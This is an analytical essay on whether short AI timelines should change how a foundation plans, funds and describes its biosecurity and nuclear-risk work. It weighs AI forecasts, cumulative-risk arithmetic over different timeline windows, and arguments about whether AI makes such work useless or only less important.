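# Should short AI timelines change how biosecurity and nuclear risk work is framed?

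## The decision and what it depends on

Biosecurity work aims to prevent, detect and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they begin in nature, in a laboratory accident or in a deliberate attack. Nuclear risk reduction aims to make nuclear war less likely, and less destructive if it starts. Both fields are decades older than modern AI, and some of their funders now wonder whether to reorganize them around AI.

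Suppose a foundation spends $20 million a year, split evenly between biosecurity and nuclear risk. Its board now believes in short AI timelines, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive within about a decade. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One trustee wants every grant tied to an AI scenario. Another objects that influenza is a threat even without AI. The staff have to bring a plan to the next meeting.

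The foundation's biosecurity grantees test wastewater for unfamiliar viruses, press companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order, and work on vaccines that factories could produce quickly. Some build threat-agnostic defences, such as masks or clean indoor air, which work whatever the source of the threat. The nuclear grantees mostly analyse arsenals, host unofficial meetings between retired officials of rival states, and argue for treaties and crisis hotlines. Several study nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and rules through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Projects in the two fields differ a lot in lead time, the years between starting a project and its first effect on risk. For example, a mask stockpile might take one year and a treaty might take ten or more.

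### Three choices under one word

When the trustees talk about "framing" the work around AI, they could mean changing which scenarios the staff plan for, which projects the foundation funds, or how it describes the work to other people. A programme can change one of these without changing the others. The staff could rewrite a pandemic exercise so that the imagined attacker has AI help, and keep every existing grant. They could move $2 million from treaty research to DNA screening and never mention AI in public. Or they could buy the same respirators as last year and tell a technology donor that respirators protect against AI-designed viruses.

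The choices also depend on different things. A scenario is worth planning for if it is plausible and bad enough. Moving money is justified only if the new project is better than the old one, and the wording depends on the audience. A trustee who dislikes AI language in grant proposals may still accept the AI scenario in the exercise, but the board won't learn this if it votes on "an AI framing" in a single motion.

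### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The most-watched measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the agent completes with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes.

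In March 2025 the best 50% horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, reaching roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by November 2027.

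Critics have questioned both the level and the slope of that curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizon on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

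A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and METR's curve is a poor guide to when AI will do messy real-world work.

METR's staff have also seen models do poorly on tasks where success is hard to check. When they asked models to design new AI evaluations, they judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

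The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

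Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

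The group's dates also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new data. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. A foundation that makes three-year grants cannot rebuild its portfolio every time such a forecast shifts by a year.

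Broader panels expect slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039.

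Another of the institute's questions is closer to what the board means by transformative. It uses a ten-level scale of technological impact, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. If both levels count as transformative, the combined chance is 35%. Superforecasters gave a slightly lower figure.

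There is some reason to move these dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted in six months took six to eighteen. For example, the institute's own expert panel expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. However, Todd scored short-range predictions about what AI can do, so the findings may not apply to a forecast of social upheaval in the 2040s.

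The people nuclear grantees try to persuade may already have short AI timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. The sample included nuclear policy specialists, but 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The survey therefore probably overstates how common this view is among officials at large.

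### The case that institutions set the pace

Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while the board's definition is about its effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there can be a large gap between the two. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models.

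Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so faster discovery does little for patients until someone reforms the trials. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers flatly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Economists seem to reason in a similar way. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey in which economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raised their growth forecasts, because electrification and personal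 computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the foundation has more time before transformative AI arrives, and its slower projects have time to produce results. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers, which is a reason to favour masks and clean air on any timeline.

Their argument applies better to the foundation's nuclear work than to its biosecurity work, though, because the bottlenecks they describe are mostly inside institutions. Someone building a biological weapon in secret does not have to wait for a regulator, as a drug company does. Armed forces do have procurement rules, testing regimes and cautious commanders, so slow adoption is more likely in nuclear command and control than among terrorists. A society could therefore face AI-assisted attackers within five years even if it takes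 thirty to reorganise itself around AI.

The board's belief is therefore defensible but far from certain. One trustee could put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at one in four and another at three in four, and both could cite serious forecasters.

### What today's AI can already change

Much of the worry about AI in these fields doesn't depend on a date, so the trustees' argument about dates matters less than they might think. An AI-conditional scenario is a catastrophe that happens, or becomes much more likely, only because of AI. AI-independent risk is the part of a risk that would exist if AI made no difference to it, such as a bird flu that starts to spread between people or a false radar alarm during a crisis.

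Some AI-conditional scenarios need only today's AI. In one, a person with little laboratory training asks a chatbot why a virus culture keeps failing. How worrying that is depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Researchers can measure uplift. In another scenario, an officer at an early-warning centre uses software that merges satellite and radar data, and shows automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and miss errors it has not flagged.

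Other scenarios require transformative AI. Automated laboratories might design new pathogens faster than health agencies could respond. One nuclear power might use AI to track all of a rival's submarines. The rival might then fear losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack and feel pressure to fire first.

One can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether a scenario would still be a concern next year if all progress in AI stopped tonight. The amateur with the chatbot would be, so someone who expects transformative AI in 2070 has the same reason to guard against that amateur as someone who expects it in 2028. Trustees who argue "transformative AI is coming by 2030, so we should prepare for AI-assisted bioterrorism" may have the right conclusion, but it doesn't depend on the date they give. When a forecasting group pushes its dates back by five years, the board should reconsider its submarine-tracking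 grant and leave the chatbot-related grants alone.

The boundary moves as models improve. With time horizons growing tenfold a year, a scenario that was out of reach for the models of 2025 may need only off-the-shelf AI in 2027. Many scenarios need models that are better than today's but well short of transformative. For those, the useful date is when models gain one particular ability, and the staff can define that ability and check for it every year.

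Short timelines do affect the AI-independent part of the portfolio, because they shorten the window. A given catastrophe has some probability of happening each year, called its annual risk, and a shorter window has fewer years in which it could happen. A shorter window also leaves less time for projects with long lead times.

### Reorient, stay independent, or go project by project

People who want to reorient the work around AI argue that the threat is changing. A defence planned around a handful of highly trained attackers may fail once many more people can get expert help from AI, and a nuclear doctrine that assumes leaders have time to think may fail once AI shortens the time they have to decide. If timelines are short, they add, most of the danger that a programme can still affect lies in scenarios that depend on AI, so planning and money should go there. Their case is strongest if AI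 accounts for most of the risk in the next decade. It is weaker if transformative AI comes late, because the foundation will by then have let go of treaty experts and public health staff whom it can't quickly rehire.

Those who would keep biosecurity and nuclear risk work independent of AI argue that pandemics and nuclear crises existed long before AI and would continue without it. Many of the best protections work whatever the threat, so adding an AI scenario to a grant proposal doesn't change which supplies are stockpiled. They also worry that a field that ties its case to AI will lose its audience if AI disappoints or becomes a partisan subject. Their approach risks missing a real change in who can attack or how quickly a crisis escalates.

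The third camp would decide project by project, based on how AI affects each one. People often confuse projects that AI would make worthless with projects that keep their value but are worth less than AI work, and this camp treats them separately. A ten-year research programme might lose its value if an AI system could finish it in an afternoon in year four. AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, controls on the materials for biological weapons matter more once know-how stops being the main obstacle.

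Deciding this way takes much more staff time than applying a general rule. It also makes it easier for staff to deceive themselves. If they ask whether AI makes their current project useless, they will usually find that it doesn't, and may never ask whether a different project would now do more good.

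## Working out how much risk falls before transformative AI

The claim that short timelines make other risks less important rests on a simple calculation with two inputs. One is the annual risk, p. The other is the window, the number of years T between now and the arrival of transformative AI. The chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the window is therefore:

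1 − (1 − p)^T

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains the idea with air travel. A passenger with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight will more likely than not have at least one long delay over 100 flights. The chance under the formula is 63%.

Will Aldred used this calculation to explain to a research fellow why short timelines make nuclear risk work less important. If the annual risk of a nuclear conflict is 0.5%, the chance of one before transformative AI is 22% if that AI is 50 years away, 7% if it is 15 years away and 2.5% if it is five years away. Aldred thinks the same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics, asteroids and any other catastrophe that could come first.

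If the foundation's nuclear grantees and their allies could together cut the risk by a tenth, they would remove about 2.2 percentage points of risk over 50 years, but only a quarter of a point over five years.

Aldred's version treats the risk in each year as independent, although a crisis in one year often makes the next more dangerous. Because a nuclear war could delay transformative AI, T is the date it would arrive if no such war came first.

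### How much AI would have to raise the risk

The comparison keeps the annual risk at 0.5% whether AI arrives early or late, but rapid AI progress might make war more likely. To bring the total risk back up to 22%, the annual risk would have to be about 1.7% over a 15-year window or about 4.9% over a five-year window. A shorter window therefore lowers the total risk only if AI multiplies the annual risk by less than about 3 for the 15-year window, or about 10 for the five-year window.

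Those factors are close to 50/15 and 50/5, because when annual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. A trustee can skip the formula and ask whether AI raises the annual risk by a larger factor than it shortens the window.

Nuclear experts' forecasts help show how large a 3- or 10-fold change in risk is. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and how their answers would change if certain events happened by 2030. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply the median expert's forecast by 2.3. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple it, and a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test would quadruple it.

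So AI would have to be about as dangerous as a Russian-American shooting war to make up for a 15-year window, and considerably more dangerous than a deliberate nuclear detonation to make up for a five-year one. The comparison is loose because these factors apply to the whole forecast up to 2045, and the middle half of the experts' estimates for the detonation ranged from 1.5 to 31 times.

Only the extra annual risk from faster progress counts towards these factors. Any danger from chatbots already on sale doesn't count, because it raises the totals for both early and late dates.

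### When the date is uncertain

Nobody on the board knows the length of the window, so the staff should average over several. Suppose they put 50% on five years, 30% on 15 years and 20% on 50 years. These weights are only illustrative, and they favour early dates more than the surveyed experts do. At 0.5% a year, the total is:

(0.5 × 2.5%) + (0.3 × 7.2%) + (0.2 × 22.2%) = 7.8%

Over half of that 7.8% comes from the 50-year case, although it has only a fifth of the weight. The five-year case, which the staff think most likely, contributes about a sixth. If they had used only the five-year case, they would have put the risk at 2.5%, less than a third of the average.

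Someone who believes in short timelines can therefore still find that most of the nuclear risk they should worry about comes from scenarios where that belief is wrong. The small probability on late dates should also be estimated with some care, because moving ten percentage points of probability from 50 years to five would lower the total from 7.8% to 5.9%.

The two trustees who put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at one in four and three in four can do the same calculation. If the first gives a 25% chance that it arrives in five years, 25% in 15 years and 50% in 50 years, the risk that falls before it arrives is 13.5%. If the second gives those arrival times 75%, 15% and 10%, the risk is 5.2%. Their disagreement about timelines changes the answer by a factor of about 2.6.

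### Published estimates of the annual risk

Aldred chose 0.5% as an example, but it is close to at least one published forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 superforecasters and experts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, which is about 0.5% a year.

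Larger catastrophes are less likely. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how likely 10 million deaths were by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, which come to 0.24% and 0.05% a year over about 21 years. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so some experts' estimates imply an annual risk near 1%.

Older surveys covered smaller events and produced higher estimates. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that time, which is consistent with a 20% forecast but is still a reason not to base a budget on the 2.2% figure.

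The lowest figures are for existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example by extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of nuclear war causing this at 0.1% over the next century, or 0.001% a year. He put the chance from biology at 3.3%, or about 0.03% a year, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), thought this range was too narrow and suggested that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude may be appropriate.

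Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about a less extreme biological event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median probability for 2028 was 0.3%. A newer survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also found a median of 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that AI had not measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial. Its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Both questions cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

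Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the XPT experts gave a 3% chance, about 0.04% a year, that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.8%. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* has a higher estimate for a less severe event. In late 2025, its crowd forecast was a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030. That is nearly 2% a year, but the question also includes animal and crop diseases.

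The table applies the formula to some of these numbers. The last column uses the same illustrative weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Event and source | Annual risk | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years | Mixed window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack, 2005 survey | 2.2% | 11% | 28% | 67% | 27% |
| Nuclear conflict, Aldred's example | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million, experts in Williams and colleagues | 0.24% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11% | 3.9% |
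| The same, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war, Ord | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Human-caused epidemic kills 100,000, Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 14% | 4.9% |
| Similar outbreak, Parry and colleagues after the trial | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity, XPT experts | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
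| Existential catastrophe from biology, Ord | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The choice of catastrophe affects the risk estimates far more than the date of transformative AI does. Raising the threshold from 10 million deaths to existential catastrophe cuts the nuclear figure more than 200-fold, while the trustees' disagreement about timelines changes it less than threefold. The choice of catastrophe also changes which field looks more dangerous. Ord's estimates put existential risk from biology at over 30 times that from nuclear war, but the two fields' estimates for smaller disasters are fairly close. The board should therefore decide which catastrophes it wants to prevent before it debates whether transformative AI will arrive in 2030 or 2040.

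In almost every row, though, the 50-year risk is about nine or ten times the five-year risk. The relative effect of a short window hardly depends on whose estimate of annual risk is right, so the staff can study it without first settling the dispute between experts and superforecasters.

### Whether transformative AI ends the old risks

The calculation includes only the risk before transformative AI arrives. Aldred thought this was fair because the world would be so different afterwards. Michael Aird largely agreed with the argument but doubted this step. He thought it was at least 50% likely to be roughly right, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely right.

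Aird's reason was that countries, religions and political systems lasted for decades or centuries after the industrial revolution, the usual yardstick for transformative AI. People who had pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before industrialisation began also had good effects on the world afterwards. They could probably have predicted those effects, which didn't depend on changing how industrialisation went.

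The examples have the benefit of hindsight, and many campaigns of the 1700s presumably left nothing behind. Still, the objection makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nuclear risk simply continues at 0.5% a year after transformative AI arrives. With a five-year window, the chance of nuclear conflict in the next 50 years that today's work might still influence is then:

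(0.5 × 2.5%) + (0.5 × 22.2%) = 12.3%

That is five times the figure for the window alone. A grant gets credit for the later years only if its effects last. For example, a project might cut the risk by a tenth before transformative AI and, if the old risk continues, by a twentieth afterwards. It would then remove about 0.25 percentage points of risk before the transition and 0.5 after it, so two-thirds of its value would come from years that Aldred's calculation leaves out.

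A respirator that wears out in ten years gets little of this credit, but an agreement that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches might get a lot if governments still respect it. Aird also noted that knowing where the industrial revolution would happen would have helped reformers concentrate on the countries about to become powerful. A foundation that expects short timelines could likewise give more weight to nuclear agreements among the states that lead in AI.

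### Whether the annual risk stays constant

A constant annual risk is a reasonable first guess for nuclear war. Williams and colleagues converted the XPT forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity into annual rates. The experts' rate is 0.11% up to 2030, 0.12% up to 2050 and 0.11% up to 2100. The superforecasters' rates are about half as high and nearly as flat. Some participants argued that the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan made the next few years unusually dangerous, while others called this recency bias.

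The pattern is different for human extinction. In the same Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through nuclear weapons at 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100. By those medians, only about 1% of the risk falls in the first tenth of the period. If that is right, a five-year window excludes even more of the extinction risk than the formula implies, although medians this small are shaky.

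*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that biological risk will climb during the window. According to the essay, nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but biologists will probably learn how within a century. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, that knowledge will arrive by 2036. Chatbots that refuse dangerous requests don't prevent this, because the danger comes from the general advance of science. AI could remove the danger only once it was powerful enough to control what everyone does with biology, and the risk would keep rising until then.

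Readers who replied to the essay disputed several of these steps. One objected that it assumes biological research will speed up while the institutions that manage it will not. They also pointed to cybersecurity, where defenders with early access to a powerful model can fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Another thought that governments could probably have built a world-ending pathogen for decades but had no reason to, so what matters is how much AI helps terrorists. A third said that developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence instead of speeding up everything at once.

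The patching example is weaker than it looks, because a company can send out a software update overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, and people may refuse it. Defence in biology will probably lag for some years, so the argument seems right that risk would rise, even if extinction risk is the wrong measure. It is much harder to say how steeply risk would rise.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. At 0.3% a year, the chance of such an epidemic over 50 years would be 14%. At 1.5%, it would be 20% over 15 years and 7% over five. The fivefold rise in annual risk would therefore more than offset a cut in the window from 50 years to 15, but not a cut to five.

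Two things weaken this evidence. First, most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so any danger it brought can't be an effect of fast progress from now on. Second, the later survey found smaller rises. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast would go from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double, if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, and to 1.3%, a little more than quadruple, if half the novices succeeded.

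Safeguards could also keep the factor low. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, the experts put the annual risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders, they put it at 0.4%.

None of these forecasts covers the last years before transformative AI, when models would be much stronger. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.3% and doubles every year. The cumulative risk after five years is 9%, six times what a constant rate would give. A sixth year raises it to 18%, which is more than the total from 50 years at a constant 0.3%. The doubling is invented, but it shows that the constant-risk formula is a poor guide to biological risk if that risk is rising quickly. A one-year error in the date of transformative AI could then change the total almost as much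 as going from a 15-year to a 50-year window at constant risk.

### Caution about dangerous information

Some research findings would help attackers more than anyone else. Biosecurity specialists try to keep such findings from being published, and are careful even about discussing them. For instance, the XPT organisers left the questions on the worst engineered pandemics out of the main tournament and put them in a separate survey that asked only for numbers, because they feared that written reasoning might give someone ideas.

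Short timelines may not make this caution less valuable, even though a secret kept today protects fewer years. If the danger depends on how far biology has advanced, and AI compresses 50 years of advances into five, the annual risk rises about tenfold while the window becomes ten times shorter, so the total risk stays about the same. This is the break-even case from earlier. For example, a risk of 0.5% a year for 50 years becomes 4.9% a year for five years, and the total is 22% either way.

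The benefit of withholding a method also depends on how long it stays secret. If other scientists would rediscover it in 30 years at the normal pace, they might need only three with AI. If AI also shortens the period of danger from 50 years to five, the secret still covers 60% of the danger. That share falls if AI speeds up rediscovery more than the rest of biology, and rises if rediscovery still needs slow laboratory work.

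Caution also takes effect immediately, while projects with long lead times may produce nothing before transformative AI arrives. But the argument depends on danger following scientific progress fairly closely. The risk of a laboratory accident with a known virus depends more on how many people handle it and how carefully, and AI wouldn't necessarily increase that risk tenfold.

Nuclear danger depends even less on research. The warheads and missiles already exist, and the timing of crises over Taiwan or Ukraine depends on politics. If transformative AI arrived in five years instead of 50, those five years would not contain 50 years' worth of such crises. Unless AI adds new nuclear dangers, the foundation should therefore apply most of the discount for a short window to its nuclear grants, except where their effects would outlast the transition. It should apply much less of the discount to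 work that keeps dangerous biological knowledge from spreading.

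## Telling whether AI makes other work useless or only less important

A short window reduces what a pandemic or nuclear grant can achieve, but some people argue that AI makes such grants pointless. AI undercuts a project if it removes the project's value, and outweighs it if the project keeps its value but AI work is worth more. For example, a retired arms negotiator who has nothing to offer AI research should stop working on arms control if AI undercuts it, but carry on if AI only outweighs it, because she can't do AI work instead.

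In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined three arguments that AI undercuts work on other problems. Their main example was factory farming, but the arguments also apply to pandemics and nuclear war.

### Three arguments that AI undercuts other work

The optimistic argument assumes an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than any person and does what people want. It could design a vaccine in an afternoon and perhaps broker a disarmament treaty, so there would be little point in people working on either today.

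Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that whatever a project achieves before then still counts. Respirators that save lives in a 2028 pandemic are useful even if AI ends pandemics in 2031. They add that a superintelligence could presumably solve AI safety too, yet few people conclude that AI safety work is useless. That parallel is imperfect, because someone has to make the AI safe before anyone can trust it to solve AI safety.

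They argue more convincingly that optimists rarely explain how AI would turn an invention into a solution. Excellent HIV treatments exist, for example, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure used to deliver them. They cite an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Using AI to prevent pandemics might also be dangerous. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that rushing to build an AI that can police all of biology would leave less time to make that AI safe.

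Pessimists think a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, will kill everyone or take permanent control, so progress on other problems won't last. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that a worldwide nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet hardly anyone wants to stop all other work until nuclear weapons are gone. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from AI over a century at 1 in 10, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, but the two risks differ only in degree.

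If an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, a project whose benefits come only afterwards keeps 90% of its expected value. At 30%, it keeps 70%. This argument would make pandemic work worthless only if catastrophe were nearly certain, and even then it wouldn't reduce the benefits that come before the catastrophe.

The last argument is that AI will change technology, politics and people's values so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so a foundation should save its money and plan again afterwards. But there will always be more information to wait for, and a foundation that waits will lose its experts to other jobs. Some knowledge will also stay useful, because people will still catch airborne diseases by breathing and nuclear rivals will still fear a surprise attack.

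Unfinished work may be useful too. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI can continue research that humans have only begun, and will do it better if people already understand the subject well. Its examples come from theoretical AI research, but the argument might also apply to a half-finished vaccine programme. It would be harder for AI to take over a relationship that American and Chinese officials had only begun to build.

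Clatterbuck and her co-author also cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or one government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened, and traditional diplomacy and conventional forces continued to matter. But the world came close to nuclear war more than once, so Russell may have judged the danger correctly even though his prediction failed.

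### The premises they share

According to Clatterbuck and her co-author, all three arguments have roughly the same structure:

1. The AI transition is a bottleneck. The value of the future depends on how it goes, and work on other problems has no significant effect of its own.
2. If so, the only effective work is work that makes the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes the transition go well.

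Only direct work on AI would then be effective. The authors admit this version is too strong, since someone can think AI matters most without thinking everything else is useless.

The bottleneck premise is most plausible if transformative AI is a single event that leads quickly to either utopia or ruin. If it is an uneven process that takes decades, pandemics and nuclear crises will keep happening during it and will have lasting effects of their own. A large enough nuclear war could prevent the transition.

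The premise that only direct AI work helps looks weaker still. A war between the United States and China would presumably end any hope of their agreeing on AI safety. Clatterbuck and her co-author think pathogen surveillance and the international cooperation behind it could also be useful in an AI crisis. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges people who want the AI transition to go well to look beyond traditional AI safety, for example at the concentration of power and at AI's effects on how people reason.

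Direct AI work has problems too. If the future is too unpredictable for nuclear diplomacy to have reliable effects, it is probably too unpredictable for much AI policy work as well. Some safety-minded people have founded or funded AI companies, and so may have sped up the technology they feared.

These points make it hard to argue that a respirator grant does nothing, but they don't show that it is the best way to improve the AI transition.

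### Which problems AI could solve

Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest asking which obstacles a project faces. They are fairly confident that AI can overcome technical obstacles and expect it to help with economic ones, but are much less sure about political and cultural ones. They admit, though, that people have a poor record of predicting what AI will be good at. A project that faces several of these obstacles is harder for AI to finish alone. To use invented numbers, suppose AI had a 90% chance of overcoming the technical obstacle, 80% for the economic one, and 40% each for the political and cultural ones. If the four were independent, AI would have about a 12% chance of overcoming them all, compared with 72% for a project that faced only the first two.

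They also ask whether AI also helps opponents. Nobody is using AI to help malaria resist drugs, but in a dispute between governments both sides will use it.

A stockpile of respirators is a good biosecurity test case for the foundation. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that a reusable rubber respirator lasts 20 years in storage, filters out 99% of particles and can go six months without new filters. If two people wear one each, only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. He thought $50 million, or five years of the foundation's biosecurity budget, could protect all of Norway. The nuclear test case is a crisis hotline between two rival states.

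| Obstacle | Respirator stockpile | Crisis hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Good designs exist | Secure lines exist |
| Economic | AI might make production cheaper | Already cheap |
| Political | Someone has to pay before an outbreak | Both governments have to agree, and keep the line open in a crisis |
| Cultural | People have to wear them | Leaders have to pick up and believe what they hear |
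| Do opponents gain from AI? | Only a little, because filters also stop particles that carry a new germ | Yes, because either side could use AI to deceive the other |

AI is unlikely to solve either project's problem first, because the hard parts are political and cultural. This is less likely for the hotline than for the other project, though the hotline may also be less likely to succeed. AI is more likely to overtake the work funded by a grant for basic vaccine research, because the grant pays largely for technical progress. The same is true of a nuclear grant that pays analysts to count missiles in satellite photographs.

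### When AI work is simply worth more

One commenter on the article objected that it had left out the main argument for working on AI. The commenter accepted that a lot of other work is about as valuable as it ever was, but thought AI is so important that working on it is nearly always better. In that case, it hardly matters whether AI makes other work less valuable.

Clatterbuck agreed that the question would lose its importance if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but doubted that this is generally true. Some projects outside AI might have huge effects that AI is unlikely to bring about by itself. Others, such as controls on the materials for biological weapons, become more valuable with AI.

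That effect could be large. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers can work out how to make a weapon, and half of those can get the materials. Controls that cut that share from half to a quarter stop 0.5% of all would-be attackers. If AI raises the 2% to 20%, the same controls stop 5%, so they are worth ten times as much. The reader thought such cases were rare and would want strong arguments before believing in one.

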